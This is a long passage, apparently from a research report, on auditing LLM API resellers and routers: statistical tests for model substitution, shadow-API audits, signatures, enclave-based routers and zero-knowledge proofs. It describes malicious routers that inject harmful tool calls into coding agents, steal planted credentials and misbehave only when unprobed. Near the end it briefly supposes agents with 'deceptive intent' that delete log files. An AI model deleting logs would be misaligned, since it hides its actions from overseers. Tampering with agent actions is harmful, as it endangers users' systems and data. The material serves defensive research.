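MMD = 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

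This is also the squared distance between the points (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7).

Long answers are almost never identical, so this kernel would be useless for them in small samples. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences between models. If one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, the MMD between them is zero, although they never give the same answer. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem for agents by looking at which tool the model chooses from a fixed list. With an exact-match kernel on a finite list, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

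Real samples never give exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. The permutation test answers this without any further sampling:

1. Collect answers from the reference and from the endpoint, and compute the MMD between the two piles.
2. Mix all the answers together, ignoring where they came from.
3. Deal them at random into two new piles of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again.
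4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
5. Count the shuffles that gave an MMD at least as large as the original one. Their share is the p-value.
6. Reject H₀ if the p-value is below the chosen false positive rate.

If the reference and endpoint samples came from the same distribution, their labels are interchangeable, and the test statistic for the original split should be typical of those obtained by shuffling the labels. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, p = 0.012, and an auditor using a 5% significance level would reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

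In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the Hamming test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, but the power varied widely. Against 8-bit quantization, it was 79% for Llama-3 8B and 8% for Llama-3.1 8B. Complete model swaps were much easier to detect. The test caught every swap between model families and about three quarters of the hardest swaps within the Llama family.

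Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

That result doesn't show that Perplexity ran a different model. Its answers were less varied than the reference answers, which would also happen if a host ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimization that changes the distribution of answers. One of them, Together AI, passed all its tests. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says the company learned of the results only on publication.

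### Why partial substitution is hard to see

A reseller can hide by substituting only some of the traffic. Suppose the endpoint answers a share s of requests with a substitute R and the rest with the named model P, so that Q = (1 − s)P + sR. MMD is the squared distance between the average features of two distributions. Write μ for such an average. Then

μ_Q − μ_P = (1 − s)μ_P + sμ_R − μ_P = s(μ_R − μ_P)

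and squaring the length of both sides gives

MMD(P, Q) = s² × MMD(P, R).

With s = 0.2, the MMD falls to 4% of its original value. In the yes-or-no example, the endpoint would now answer "yes" 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54% of the time, and the MMD would be 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072, down from 0.18. The random variation between samples stays about the same, so keeping the same power takes roughly 1/s² = 25 times as many answers, or about 100 times as many when s = 0.1.

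Cai and colleagues observed this effect when they mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the 8-bit versions and ran the Hamming test 100 times at each proportion. When the quantized version supplied 20% of the answers, the power was close to 5%. The false positive rate was also 5%, so the test was no better than random guessing. For smaller models the power stayed below 20%, and usually near 5%, even when every answer came from the quantized version. Gao and colleagues' 79% for Llama-3 8B suggests that model size isn't the whole explanation, but an auditor can't know beforehand which models' quantized versions will be easy to detect.

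### What token probabilities add

If an API returns the probability of each token, the auditor can compare them with those from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only test, because even quantization changes the probabilities noticeably. The comparison still needs some tolerance, because different chips and serving programs round numbers differently and so produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. When the researchers told several hosts always to pick the likeliest token, the answers never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 prompts.

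A dishonest provider can also decline to return the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

An auditor with the weights can get around this by running the endpoint's text through a local copy and computing how likely each token was. Zhu and colleagues proposed one such method, the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) explains. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, and scores them by how highly the local model ranks their tokens. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores, so scores that repeatedly fall near one end indicate a difference in the model or how it is run.

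*API-TAIL* adds a way to distinguish model substitution from legitimate changes in settings. Changing the temperature or adding a system prompt shifts all of a host's answers a little, whereas substituting another model for 10% of traffic leaves most answers unchanged and produces a few odd ones. The auditor therefore removes the common shift first, then counts the odd answers.

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position t, let sₜ be the surprisal of the actual token, Hₜ the average surprisal the local model would expect there, and σₜ² the variance. The score of an answer is

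z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²).

A typical answer scores around zero. The auditor computes the scores at many temperatures and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero, which removes the shift common to all the scores. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in 740 typical answers would score that high. To set a limit on this count, the auditor runs the real model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that 95% of honest samples stay within for each configuration, and uses the largest.

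TokenRhythm tried this on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint triggered a false alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When 10% of traffic was substituted, an audit of 200 requests detected the main substitutes 33% or 69% of the time for Qwen, depending on the request settings, and 89% or 100% of the time for Gemma. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

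The method failed badly in one case. With the provider's default settings, it never detected an older Qwen model served from the developer's own platform at 10% substitution, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The same model was fairly easy to detect when served from another host, so the serving settings can matter as much as the model.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT models. Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, needs only the API. It uses questions about facts that a model only just knows. Most models agree on well-known facts, and on very obscure ones a model gives a different answer each time. Between these extremes, one model may keep giving the same answer to a question, right or wrong, while others often give a different one.

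The researchers prompt the official API to generate such facts, all with numerical answers, then repeat the questions under varied settings and keep those it answers consistently. New questions are easy to produce and look like ordinary trivia, so a reseller can't easily keep a list of them.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they kept 224 questions. In a further round, the official endpoint's answers differed from its stored ones about three times, or 1.3% of the time. Because such a small count could be luck, the researchers use the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, about 4.4%. An honest reseller could give around ten mismatches without looking suspicious. They flag an endpoint if a model with a 4.4% mismatch rate would produce at least that many mismatches less than 5% of the time. One platform's "Sonnet 4.6" gave about 30 mismatches and failed, and another's gave about 12 and passed.

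Across 16 commercial models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller might have a financial or practical reason to make, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests with no substitution. Partial substitution was harder to detect. In simulations from stored answers, KBF needed two rounds of questions to detect it 95% of the time, and the reseller had to be substituting at least 15% to 34% of requests for cheap substitutes, or 22% to 55% for substitutes of the same class. A reseller who substitutes the model on one request in ten would still have a reasonable chance of passing.

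Most comparisons between these methods come from people promoting one of them. An exception is Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, who used LLMmap and model equality testing to audit resellers and first tried both on six endpoints whose true models they knew. Their figures for model equality testing look very different from those of its competitors:

| Evaluation | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutions caught |
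|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: known endpoints, all traffic substituted | 4.67% of decisions | 81.33% of decisions |
| Fang and colleagues: varied role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents | 29 of 30 trials | 60 of 60 trials |
| *API-TAIL*: 10% of traffic substituted, threshold set to tolerate honest settings | at most 0.5% of audits | none |

These results are compatible because the test detects any difference in the text. With a strict threshold it flags a harmless system prompt, and with a threshold loose enough to allow for system prompts it misses a small share of substitute models. An auditor can trust the test much more if they can run the reference with the same settings as the endpoint.

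### The shadow API audit

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs. These are third-party services that sell access to closed models, often in countries the developers don't serve, without documenting where requests go. The researchers found the addresses of such services in the published code of papers at two 2024 conferences, searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until it turned up nothing new. They ended with 17 services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17.

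They audited three popular services between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They treat a difference in accuracy, speed or distribution as evidence of divergent behaviour, whatever the cause. They speak of evidence of substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model. If the seller also charges for the named model, they call that a "deceptive model claim", a term that describes the mismatch and doesn't establish that the operator intended to deceive anyone.

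LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. It matched three more to the right model, but at an unusually large distance. It matched all the official APIs correctly. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with what looked like its cheaper non-reasoning model.

The reliability of the 45.83% figure depends on how often LLMmap is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' trial on known endpoints, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints. Fang and colleagues found that it flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and at that rate we would expect seven or eight.

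Some of the individual matches are also odd. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, although a reseller saves nothing by supplying a more expensive model. Two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet their accuracy on a competition mathematics test was only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, which a model that small could hardly achieve. Either the fingerprint match was wrong or the services sent different questions to different models. Some endpoints very probably served a substitute model, but the evidence is too weak to say that nearly half of them did.

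The accuracy results are harder to explain away. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, but it averaged 36.95% through the three shadow APIs. On a legal test, the shadow APIs scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official model. Yet all three endpoints matched Gemini-2.5-flash in the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, a customer who checked only the model's identity would have found nothing wrong, despite getting much less accurate answers than the official service gives.

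Safety research can be wrong in the same way. With one jailbreak method (a technique for getting a model to comply with harmful requests), the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the shadow versions about 0.67, so a researcher using a shadow API would have reported the model as safer than it was.

Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price relative to the official one and its loss of accuracy, though 24 is a small sample. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on the same platforms and found some benefit to paying more. They flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on the cheap tier at five of seven platforms, and on the expensive tier at only one. In their wider check of 28 reseller endpoints, they flagged seven, including six Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold.

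Even a correct match to another model doesn't show who made the switch. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs run on open-source software for pooling and reselling access, so an operator may be buying from another reseller and may not know which model answers. To show intent, an investigator would need the operator's routing rules or internal messages. Showing which model ran is easier, because attested hardware could in principle do it without relying on the style of the answers.

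## Can anyone prove that a message passed through unaltered?

Even when the right model writes an answer, a router can change it before the user receives it. Statistical tests for model substitution would rarely reveal this, because one altered command among a thousand genuine answers hardly affects the test result. A user needs evidence about the individual message to rule out such a change.

### Why encryption doesn't keep a router out

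Web connections normally use TLS (transport layer security), which encrypts the traffic between two computers. The server also has to present a certificate showing that it controls the address the client asked for. When an application calls a model provider directly, one encrypted connection links the two. With a router, there are two connections:

1. The application connects to the router's address, and the router presents a valid certificate for that address.
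2. The router decrypts the request and checks the customer's key.
3. The router chooses a provider and replaces the customer's key with the key of one of its own accounts there.
4. The router opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider.
5. The provider's answer arrives over the second connection. The router decrypts it, counts the tokens for billing, encrypts it again and sends it to the application.

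Between the two connections, the router holds the whole exchange in readable plaintext, including the prompt, any passwords in it, the answer and the tool calls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the application can't tell from the outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that people who choose a router agree to let it read their traffic, but not to let it change what their software does. No technical barrier stops a router that can do the first from doing the second. The arrangement is also common. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, Luo and colleagues identified 25 for which a custom model address would make sense, and 23 of those accept the user's own key or address.

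### What malicious routers have done

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers from shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. To avoid detection, two routers misbehaved only under certain conditions. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one drained cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

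Nine out of 428 is about 2%, and that figure comes from marketplace sellers and free services, so it is weak evidence about established gateways or those that companies run for themselves. But a router can expose its customers even if its operator means no harm. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys, which handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that doesn't wait for a person's approval.

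An altered answer does more damage when a program acts on it. A person may doubt a false sentence, but an agent's harness executes the tool calls it receives. A changed call can install the wrong software or send a file to a stranger while the accompanying explanation still describes the original task.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) measured what coding agents do when a router alters a model's response. They recorded model responses to three real programming tasks, then replayed them through a test router that added one harmful tool call to each run. They tested 400 different harmful calls on each task, for 1,200 runs per configuration. The changes ranged from crudely replacing the whole response to rewriting it so that the explanation matched the harmful action. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode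 blocked none of the calls.

Stricter settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to only read files, but it relies on an instruction to the model, and the router adds its harmful call after the model has finished. Some agents can have a model review each action, but the review request went through the same router. With Claude Code, the harmful calls reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the upstream model, so a developer would usually still have seen a finished job.

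Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. A list of permitted web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful calls. A second model, which the agent contacted directly instead of through the router, stopped 39% to 64%. Both defences also blocked legitimate work. When Kimi-2.7 Code was the second model, 41% to 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only three tasks. None of the agents had any way to check where a tool call came from, which explains the zeros.

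### What spot checks can establish

A cautious user can send test requests and examine the answers for changes. Suppose that the router alters each answer with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n answers all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 300 clean probes, the bound is 1%, so a router that handles 10,000 requests a day could still alter 100 of them.

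Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a large check of this kind in October 2026, reported in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They sent requests for code and installation instructions to routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. An automatic screen flagged suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and two of the researchers then examined each one. They confirmed no cases of injected content in 3,332 responses, which puts an upper bound of 0.09% on the injection rate.

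That number can mislead because answers from the same service aren't independent. The first-round responses came from 19 services, so for estimating how many services tamper at all, n is 19 and the upper bound is about 15%. If 2% of all routers tampered, a random group of 19 would include no tampering routers about two thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues' finding of no tampering is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding of nine malicious routers.

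The screen may also miss some changes. If it catches a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(nd). With 300 clean probes and a screen that catches half the changes, the bound would be 2%. Wu and colleagues don't know how sensitive their screen was.

A more serious problem is that the probes have to resemble real traffic. Suppose that a share w of a user's requests is of a kind the probes never covered, such as long conversations that contain passwords. In the worst case the router alters all of those, and the bound on the overall rate becomes

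(1 − w) × 3/n + w.

With w = 5% and 300 clean probes, the bound is about 6%, and further probes of the same kind can't bring it below 5%. Wu and colleagues sent single, harmless requests and never executed a tool, so they could have missed a router that waits for credentials or a long session. As with fingerprinting questions, a router that recognises the probes can pass only those through unaltered, and the bound then doesn't apply to other requests.

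Spot checks can still expose less dramatic changes. In the first round, four routers returned 30 tool calls in total, although the requests had forbidden them. The official APIs returned none, and the routers returned none in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the routers, their suppliers or a faulty format conversion had caused the calls.

The token counts suggest that some requests had changed too. For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while three routers reported just over 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would produce this difference. For one of the three routers, the researchers could compare the account balance before and after the test, and they found that the customer had paid for the extra tokens.

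### Signatures from the provider

The most direct proof would be a signature from the provider that produced the answer. The provider computes a hash of the request and response, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a character. It signs the hash with a secret key and publishes the matching public key. The client computes the same hash from what it sent and received, then uses the public key to check the signature. A router can read everything but can't produce a valid signature for a changed answer.

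Long answers usually arrive in pieces, so the signature also has to reveal missing or reordered ones. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a chain of hashes:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is the hash of the i-th piece together with its position, ‖ means "joined to", and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The starting value, chain₀, depends on the request. The final value therefore depends on the request and on every piece in order, and the provider needs to sign only that value. AEX also lets the client mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

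A strict signature would fail for the lamp shop because its layers change the text for legitimate reasons. AEX uses signed receipts to record these changes. The provider signs the model's original reply, the guard signs a statement that it turned this reply into a second version, and the redaction layer signs a statement that it turned the second version into one with the customer's name restored. A client that trusts both layers can then confirm that nobody else changed the answer. The receipts contain hashes instead of the text, so Maria Keller still wouldn't see the deleted sentence about Friday.

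Guan states that such signatures don't show that an answer is true, that no hidden prompt exists, that particular model weights ran, or that a declared change was reasonable. If the signer lies, the signature shows only who made the false statement. Guan has tested a prototype locally, so its behaviour with a commercial provider is unknown.

Luo and colleagues take a narrower approach called sign-c, in which the provider signs only the fields that an agent executes. Routers often change the formatting of a response without changing its meaning, which would break a signature over the exact text, so sign-c converts the tool call to a standard form before signing it. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts and rejects any response without one. The program also signs outgoing requests in the same way.

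In tests on a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than two milliseconds to a ten-second answer. The signature doesn't cover the explanation that accompanies a tool call, so a router could still change that text to mislead the reader. Luo and colleagues offer an optional encryption layer for the rest of the message.

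The provider has to cooperate, though cost is not the obstacle. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. Phala, which runs models in protected hardware, documents signed receipts with hashes of the exact request and response. Liu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the upstream model, which is too sweeping if it includes smaller hosts like these.

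These signatures have practical weaknesses. EigenLabs joins its four components without separators, so the signed text doesn't mark where the prompt ends and the output begins. This matters if a layer in between can change the prompt. NanoGPT, which resells access to other companies' models, warns that an answer can't be verified if the connection breaks partway through. In its tests, receipts from one supplier, RedPill, disappeared within a day, so a customer who became suspicious a week later would have nothing to check unless they had saved the receipt.

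Users of the large closed models are still asking for signatures. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that third-party services can't dilute or modify it. Flores (2026), in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a common format in which the provider signs its own identity and the model's name. He submitted it in August to the body that sets internet standards as an individual draft, which no one is obliged to adopt.

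### Append-only logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but shows if anyone changes or deletes an old one. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Anyone can combine them with the entry and check whether the result matches the root. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's.

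This takes few resources, but it only protects the entry after someone has written it. Liu and colleagues considered a client-side log as a defence against malicious routers. Such a log would preserve an altered answer just as it would a genuine one. It could help an investigator work out which commands an agent received, but it wouldn't stop the agent from running them.

A log would be more useful if the provider also recorded a hash of each answer it sent, since the client could then check the answer it received against that hash. Another user of OpenAI's forum suggests a simpler version in their own *Feature request*, in which OpenAI would host a read-only page for a stored response and anyone with the link could confirm that OpenAI had returned that output. Either version would depend on the provider's honesty, and a lookup after the agent has acted comes too late to prevent damage.

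An operator could also show different logs to different people. Outside observers have to compare the roots they receive to catch this.

### AEGIS, a router that its operator can't read

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS for when the provider won't cooperate. It's a router that handles the text only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on Amazon's Nitro system. The provider receives ordinary requests and doesn't need to know that AEGIS exists.

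The client's encrypted connection ends in the enclave, which passes requests and responses through unchanged and holds the list of addresses it may send text to. The rest of the router, including customer accounts, scheduling and billing, runs on the operator's ordinary machine, which Xie and colleagues treat as hostile.

A customer's first request goes through these steps:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code with instructions for building it, and records a signed description of the release in a public append-only log.
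2. The customer, or a coding agent working for them, reads the code and builds it. The build produces a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program image. If this matches the published value, the customer stores it.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the customer's computer sends the enclave a fresh random number.
4. The enclave returns an attestation that contains its measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection.
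5. The customer's program checks Amazon's signature on the attestation and compares all three values. It sends nothing if any check fails.
6. Only then does it release the prompt and the customer's key for the router.
7. The operator's machine names a provider and supplies an account key. The enclave looks up the provider's address in its built-in list and forwards the prompt unchanged.
8. The answer returns through the enclave unchanged. The operator's machine learns the token counts, the timing and whether the request succeeded.

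The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate hash ties the attestation to the connection in use. Without the hash, the operator could present a genuine attestation from one machine while handling the text on another.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters because a customer who checks the router after receiving an answer has already given it the prompt. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier attested gateways, including Phala's, for this. Phala's documentation now tells clients to tie the connection to an attested key before they send anything, so the criticism may no longer apply to Phala's gateway.

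Customers have to trust 851 lines of AEGIS's code, or 1,236 by a broader count. The nearest open-source alternative has 10,434 lines by that broader count, though it does much more inside its enclave. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in AEGIS's code to test whether coding agents could audit it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. The test was small and the researchers chose the faults, but auditing 851 lines is at least practical, whereas few customers would audit 10,000 lines after every update.

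AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request. The same relay without the enclave adds 3.7, so the protection adds about 2 milliseconds, compared with roughly a second for the model's answer. Starting a session takes another 12 milliseconds. The delay grows with the size of the request and reaches 183 milliseconds at 4 megabytes. In the researchers' tests, every kind of attack that Liu and colleagues describe succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

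The guarantee depends on the provider and its model being honest, because AEGIS only carries what they return. The customer also has to trust the hardware maker and the organizations that issue web certificates. The operator can still refuse service or cut off an answer, though the customer's software will detect that the answer is incomplete.

The operator also sees the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces. Researchers have reconstructed text from this information, because the sizes reveal the length of each token. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a router operator is unusually well placed to do this, and AEGIS doesn't yet add padding to prevent it.

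### Attestation identifies the code

An attestation identifies a program, but it doesn't show that the program is benign. If an operator wrote a router that replaced every tenth answer with an advertisement and ran it in an enclave, the hardware would still produce a valid attestation. The attestation is useful to the customer only if they compare its measurement with that of code that someone trustworthy has read.

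The comparison is simple for AEGIS because the enclave changes nothing. Once the customer has confirmed that the attested code passes text through unaltered, a valid attestation means that their text was unaltered. A middleware layer that redacts, retrieves or filters can't provide this guarantee. Its attestation can show that a particular filter ran, but the customer still has to judge whether the filter does what they want. The lamp shop could send its requests through AEGIS, but it would have to run its redaction layer on its own computers.

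Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, extend attestation to more of the router's decisions. The client states in advance which routes it permits, and the gateway may use a fallback only after a type of failure for which the client has authorized one. The gateway then signs a record of the route, the usage, the price and the complete response. The usage figure still comes from the provider, so a false count would become part of the signed record. In a controlled test, the software added 0.442 milliseconds or less to 95% of requests. That figure isn't comparable with AEGIS's 5.7 milliseconds, which was measured with a real enclave. Wang and Tian's own enclave prototype has completed only 30 live requests.

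Some hosts run the model itself in protected hardware. NEAR AI does this with open-source models and returns signed reports from Intel and Nvidia hardware. If the measurement covers the model's weights as well as the program, an attestation can also show which model ran, which AEGIS can't do. However, customers can only use models that such a host can run, which rules out closed models unless their developers take part.

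All of this depends on the hardware's keys staying secret. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, but in October 2025 TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract attestation keys from its Intel processor by tapping the memory connection. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for a program running outside an enclave, so a remote customer also has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. With AEGIS, that is Amazon rather than the router's operator, but a company that hosts models on its own servers would be both the operator and the party with physical access.

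### Recomputing a sample of answers

Someone who has a copy of the model can check answers without special hardware on the host's side. The host records the settings and the random seed for each answer. After the client has received its answers, a verifier picks some at random, runs the same requests through the trusted copy and compares the results. If a share s of the answers is wrong and the verifier checks m of them, the chance of finding at least one is

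1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

With s = 1% and m = 300, this is about 95%. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks, but the sample is real traffic, and the host can't give special treatment to requests that nobody has selected yet. The verifier's work depends on the sample size, so a host with millions of answers a day would need to repeat only a tiny fraction of them.

The comparison is difficult because models choose tokens partly at random. In Token-DiFR, described by Wu and colleagues, the host and the verifier use the same random seed, so a rerun should produce nearly all the same tokens if the host was honest. Rounding differences between chips still change an occasional token, so the verifier must allow a few mismatches.

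In TOPLOC, another method, the host attaches a compact record of some of the model's internal values to the answer. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the values agree. This is faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

Both methods require the weights, so an outside customer can use them only for open models. Wu and colleagues mention a hybrid called AFTUNE, intended for proprietary models, which checks sampled blocks of the computation inside a TEE. The verifier also needs the exact request. If a router added a hidden system prompt, an honest host's answer would fail the check, and the verifier couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether the host or the router was responsible. If the client submits only the host's records, and not the text it received, the check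 will miss anything the router changed afterwards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, the secret is usually the weights. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights W. This is a short value, similar to a hash, that fixes the weights without disclosing them. When a request x arrives, the host computes the answer y and translates the whole computation into a very large system of equations. It then produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy

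y = M_W(x).

The client checks the proof against the commitment, its own request and the answer it received. If a router had altered the request or the answer, the check would fail. Unlike recomputation, this method covers every answer that comes with a proof, and the client doesn't need the model. It also doesn't depend on a hardware key staying secret.

Producing the proof takes the host far more computation than producing the answer. That makes the method hard to justify for ordinary conversations with a large model, though it might make sense for a few important decisions made by a small one.

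The proof also doesn't establish which model the host ran. It shows that the host used the same weights as before, but a host could commit to a cheap model and give it another model's name. Someone the client trusts has to confirm which model the commitment represents. The developer could do this by signing the commitment.

### Which method supports which claim

The stronger methods all require someone other than the user to take part, and not everyone whose help is needed has a reason to give it. A provider may see little benefit in protecting customers who use a cheaper reseller, and a reseller that substitutes models is unlikely to volunteer for attestation. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, argues for this reason that detection alone can't solve the problem and that defences have to suit the incentives of users, routers and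 providers. It proposes introducing existing methods in stages, each of which immediately benefits those who adopt it.

Until that happens, a customer who needs assurance about a closed model can call the provider directly instead of using a third-party router. Their messages will still pass through the provider's own layers.

| Method | The answer arrived unaltered | The request arrived unaltered | The named model ran | Who has to take part |
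|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean spot checks | Upper bound only, for similar traffic | Clues such as token counts | No | Only the user |
| Provider signature on request and response | Yes | Yes | Only on the provider's word | Provider |
| Append-only log | No, only that nobody changed the record later | No, for the same reason | No | Whoever writes the log, and outside observers |
| Attested pass-through router, such as AEGIS | Yes, if the code is sound and the hardware secure | Yes, on the same conditions | No | Router's operator |
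| Attested model host | Yes, if the client's connection ends in the enclave | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the measurement covers the weights | Model's host |
| Recomputed sample | Probably, if the client supplies the text it received | Probably, if the client supplies the text it sent | Probably, if the verifier has the right weights | Host, and a verifier with the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone trustworthy vouches for the commitment | Model's host |

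## Can a layer that sees only text know what happens inside the model?

A layer that sees only text can rule out some explanations of what happened inside the model, but it can't single out one, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same text. Some developers and users of middleware claim more, for example that a layer monitors the model's thoughts or measures its stability. Even a customer who has proof of which model ran and that its answer arrived unaltered may not know how the model reached that answer.

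### Two mechanisms with the same answers

Suppose that two programs answer questions about how many legs an animal has, and that each question only describes the animal. Program A looks up the description in a single table:

"spins webs" → 8, "makes honey" → 6, "barks" → 4

Program B uses two tables, one from descriptions to animals and one from animals to numbers:

"spins webs" → spider → 8, "makes honey" → bee → 6, "barks" → dog → 4

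Programs A and B give the same answer to every question in the tables, but only B represents a spider at an intermediate step. Someone who reads all the questions and answers, but sees nothing else, can't tell which program is running.

A text-only layer is in the same position. Any score it computes is a function S(x, y) of the request x and the answer y. Both programs give the same y for every x, so both get the same score. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, gives

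P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(text | A) / P(text | B)].

The last fraction equals 1, so reading the text doesn't change the odds. More text or a better score doesn't help. Language models choose tokens partly at random, but the argument still holds if each possible answer has the same probability under both models.

Other layers add to the problem. If a model corrects its own mistake in an answer, it may have done so unprompted, or a harness may have sent the draft back with an instruction to check it. The user sees the same correction in both cases.

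The argument applies only to mechanisms that agree on every input, and many don't. A tester could write, "Suppose that spiders had ten legs. How many legs would the animal that spins webs have?" If B can change an entry in its second table, it will answer 10, while A will still answer 8. An answer of 10 rules out A as described, though not a version of A with an extra entry for that question. We also know that a table of every possible conversation wouldn't fit in any computer, so a model that handles millions of new questions must use something more general than a table. Many general mechanisms would still be consistent with the same text.

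### What text can support

Text is good evidence about behaviour. The lamp shop's staff might suspect from the logs that their assistant promises refunds more readily to angry customers. They can test this by writing new pairs of messages that differ only in tone and recording what they expect before sending them. If the pattern holds, they can predict the assistant's behaviour and correct it without knowing whether the model represents anger internally.

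Vendors can often restate a claim about internals as a prediction about behavior. A score for "deceptive intent" is hard to check, but a vendor could claim that agents with high scores are more likely to delete a log file than those with low scores. A customer can test that claim on tasks the vendor didn't use to design the score. New tasks are needed because a designer can nearly always find a score that fits cases they have already seen.

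### Text, token probabilities and activations

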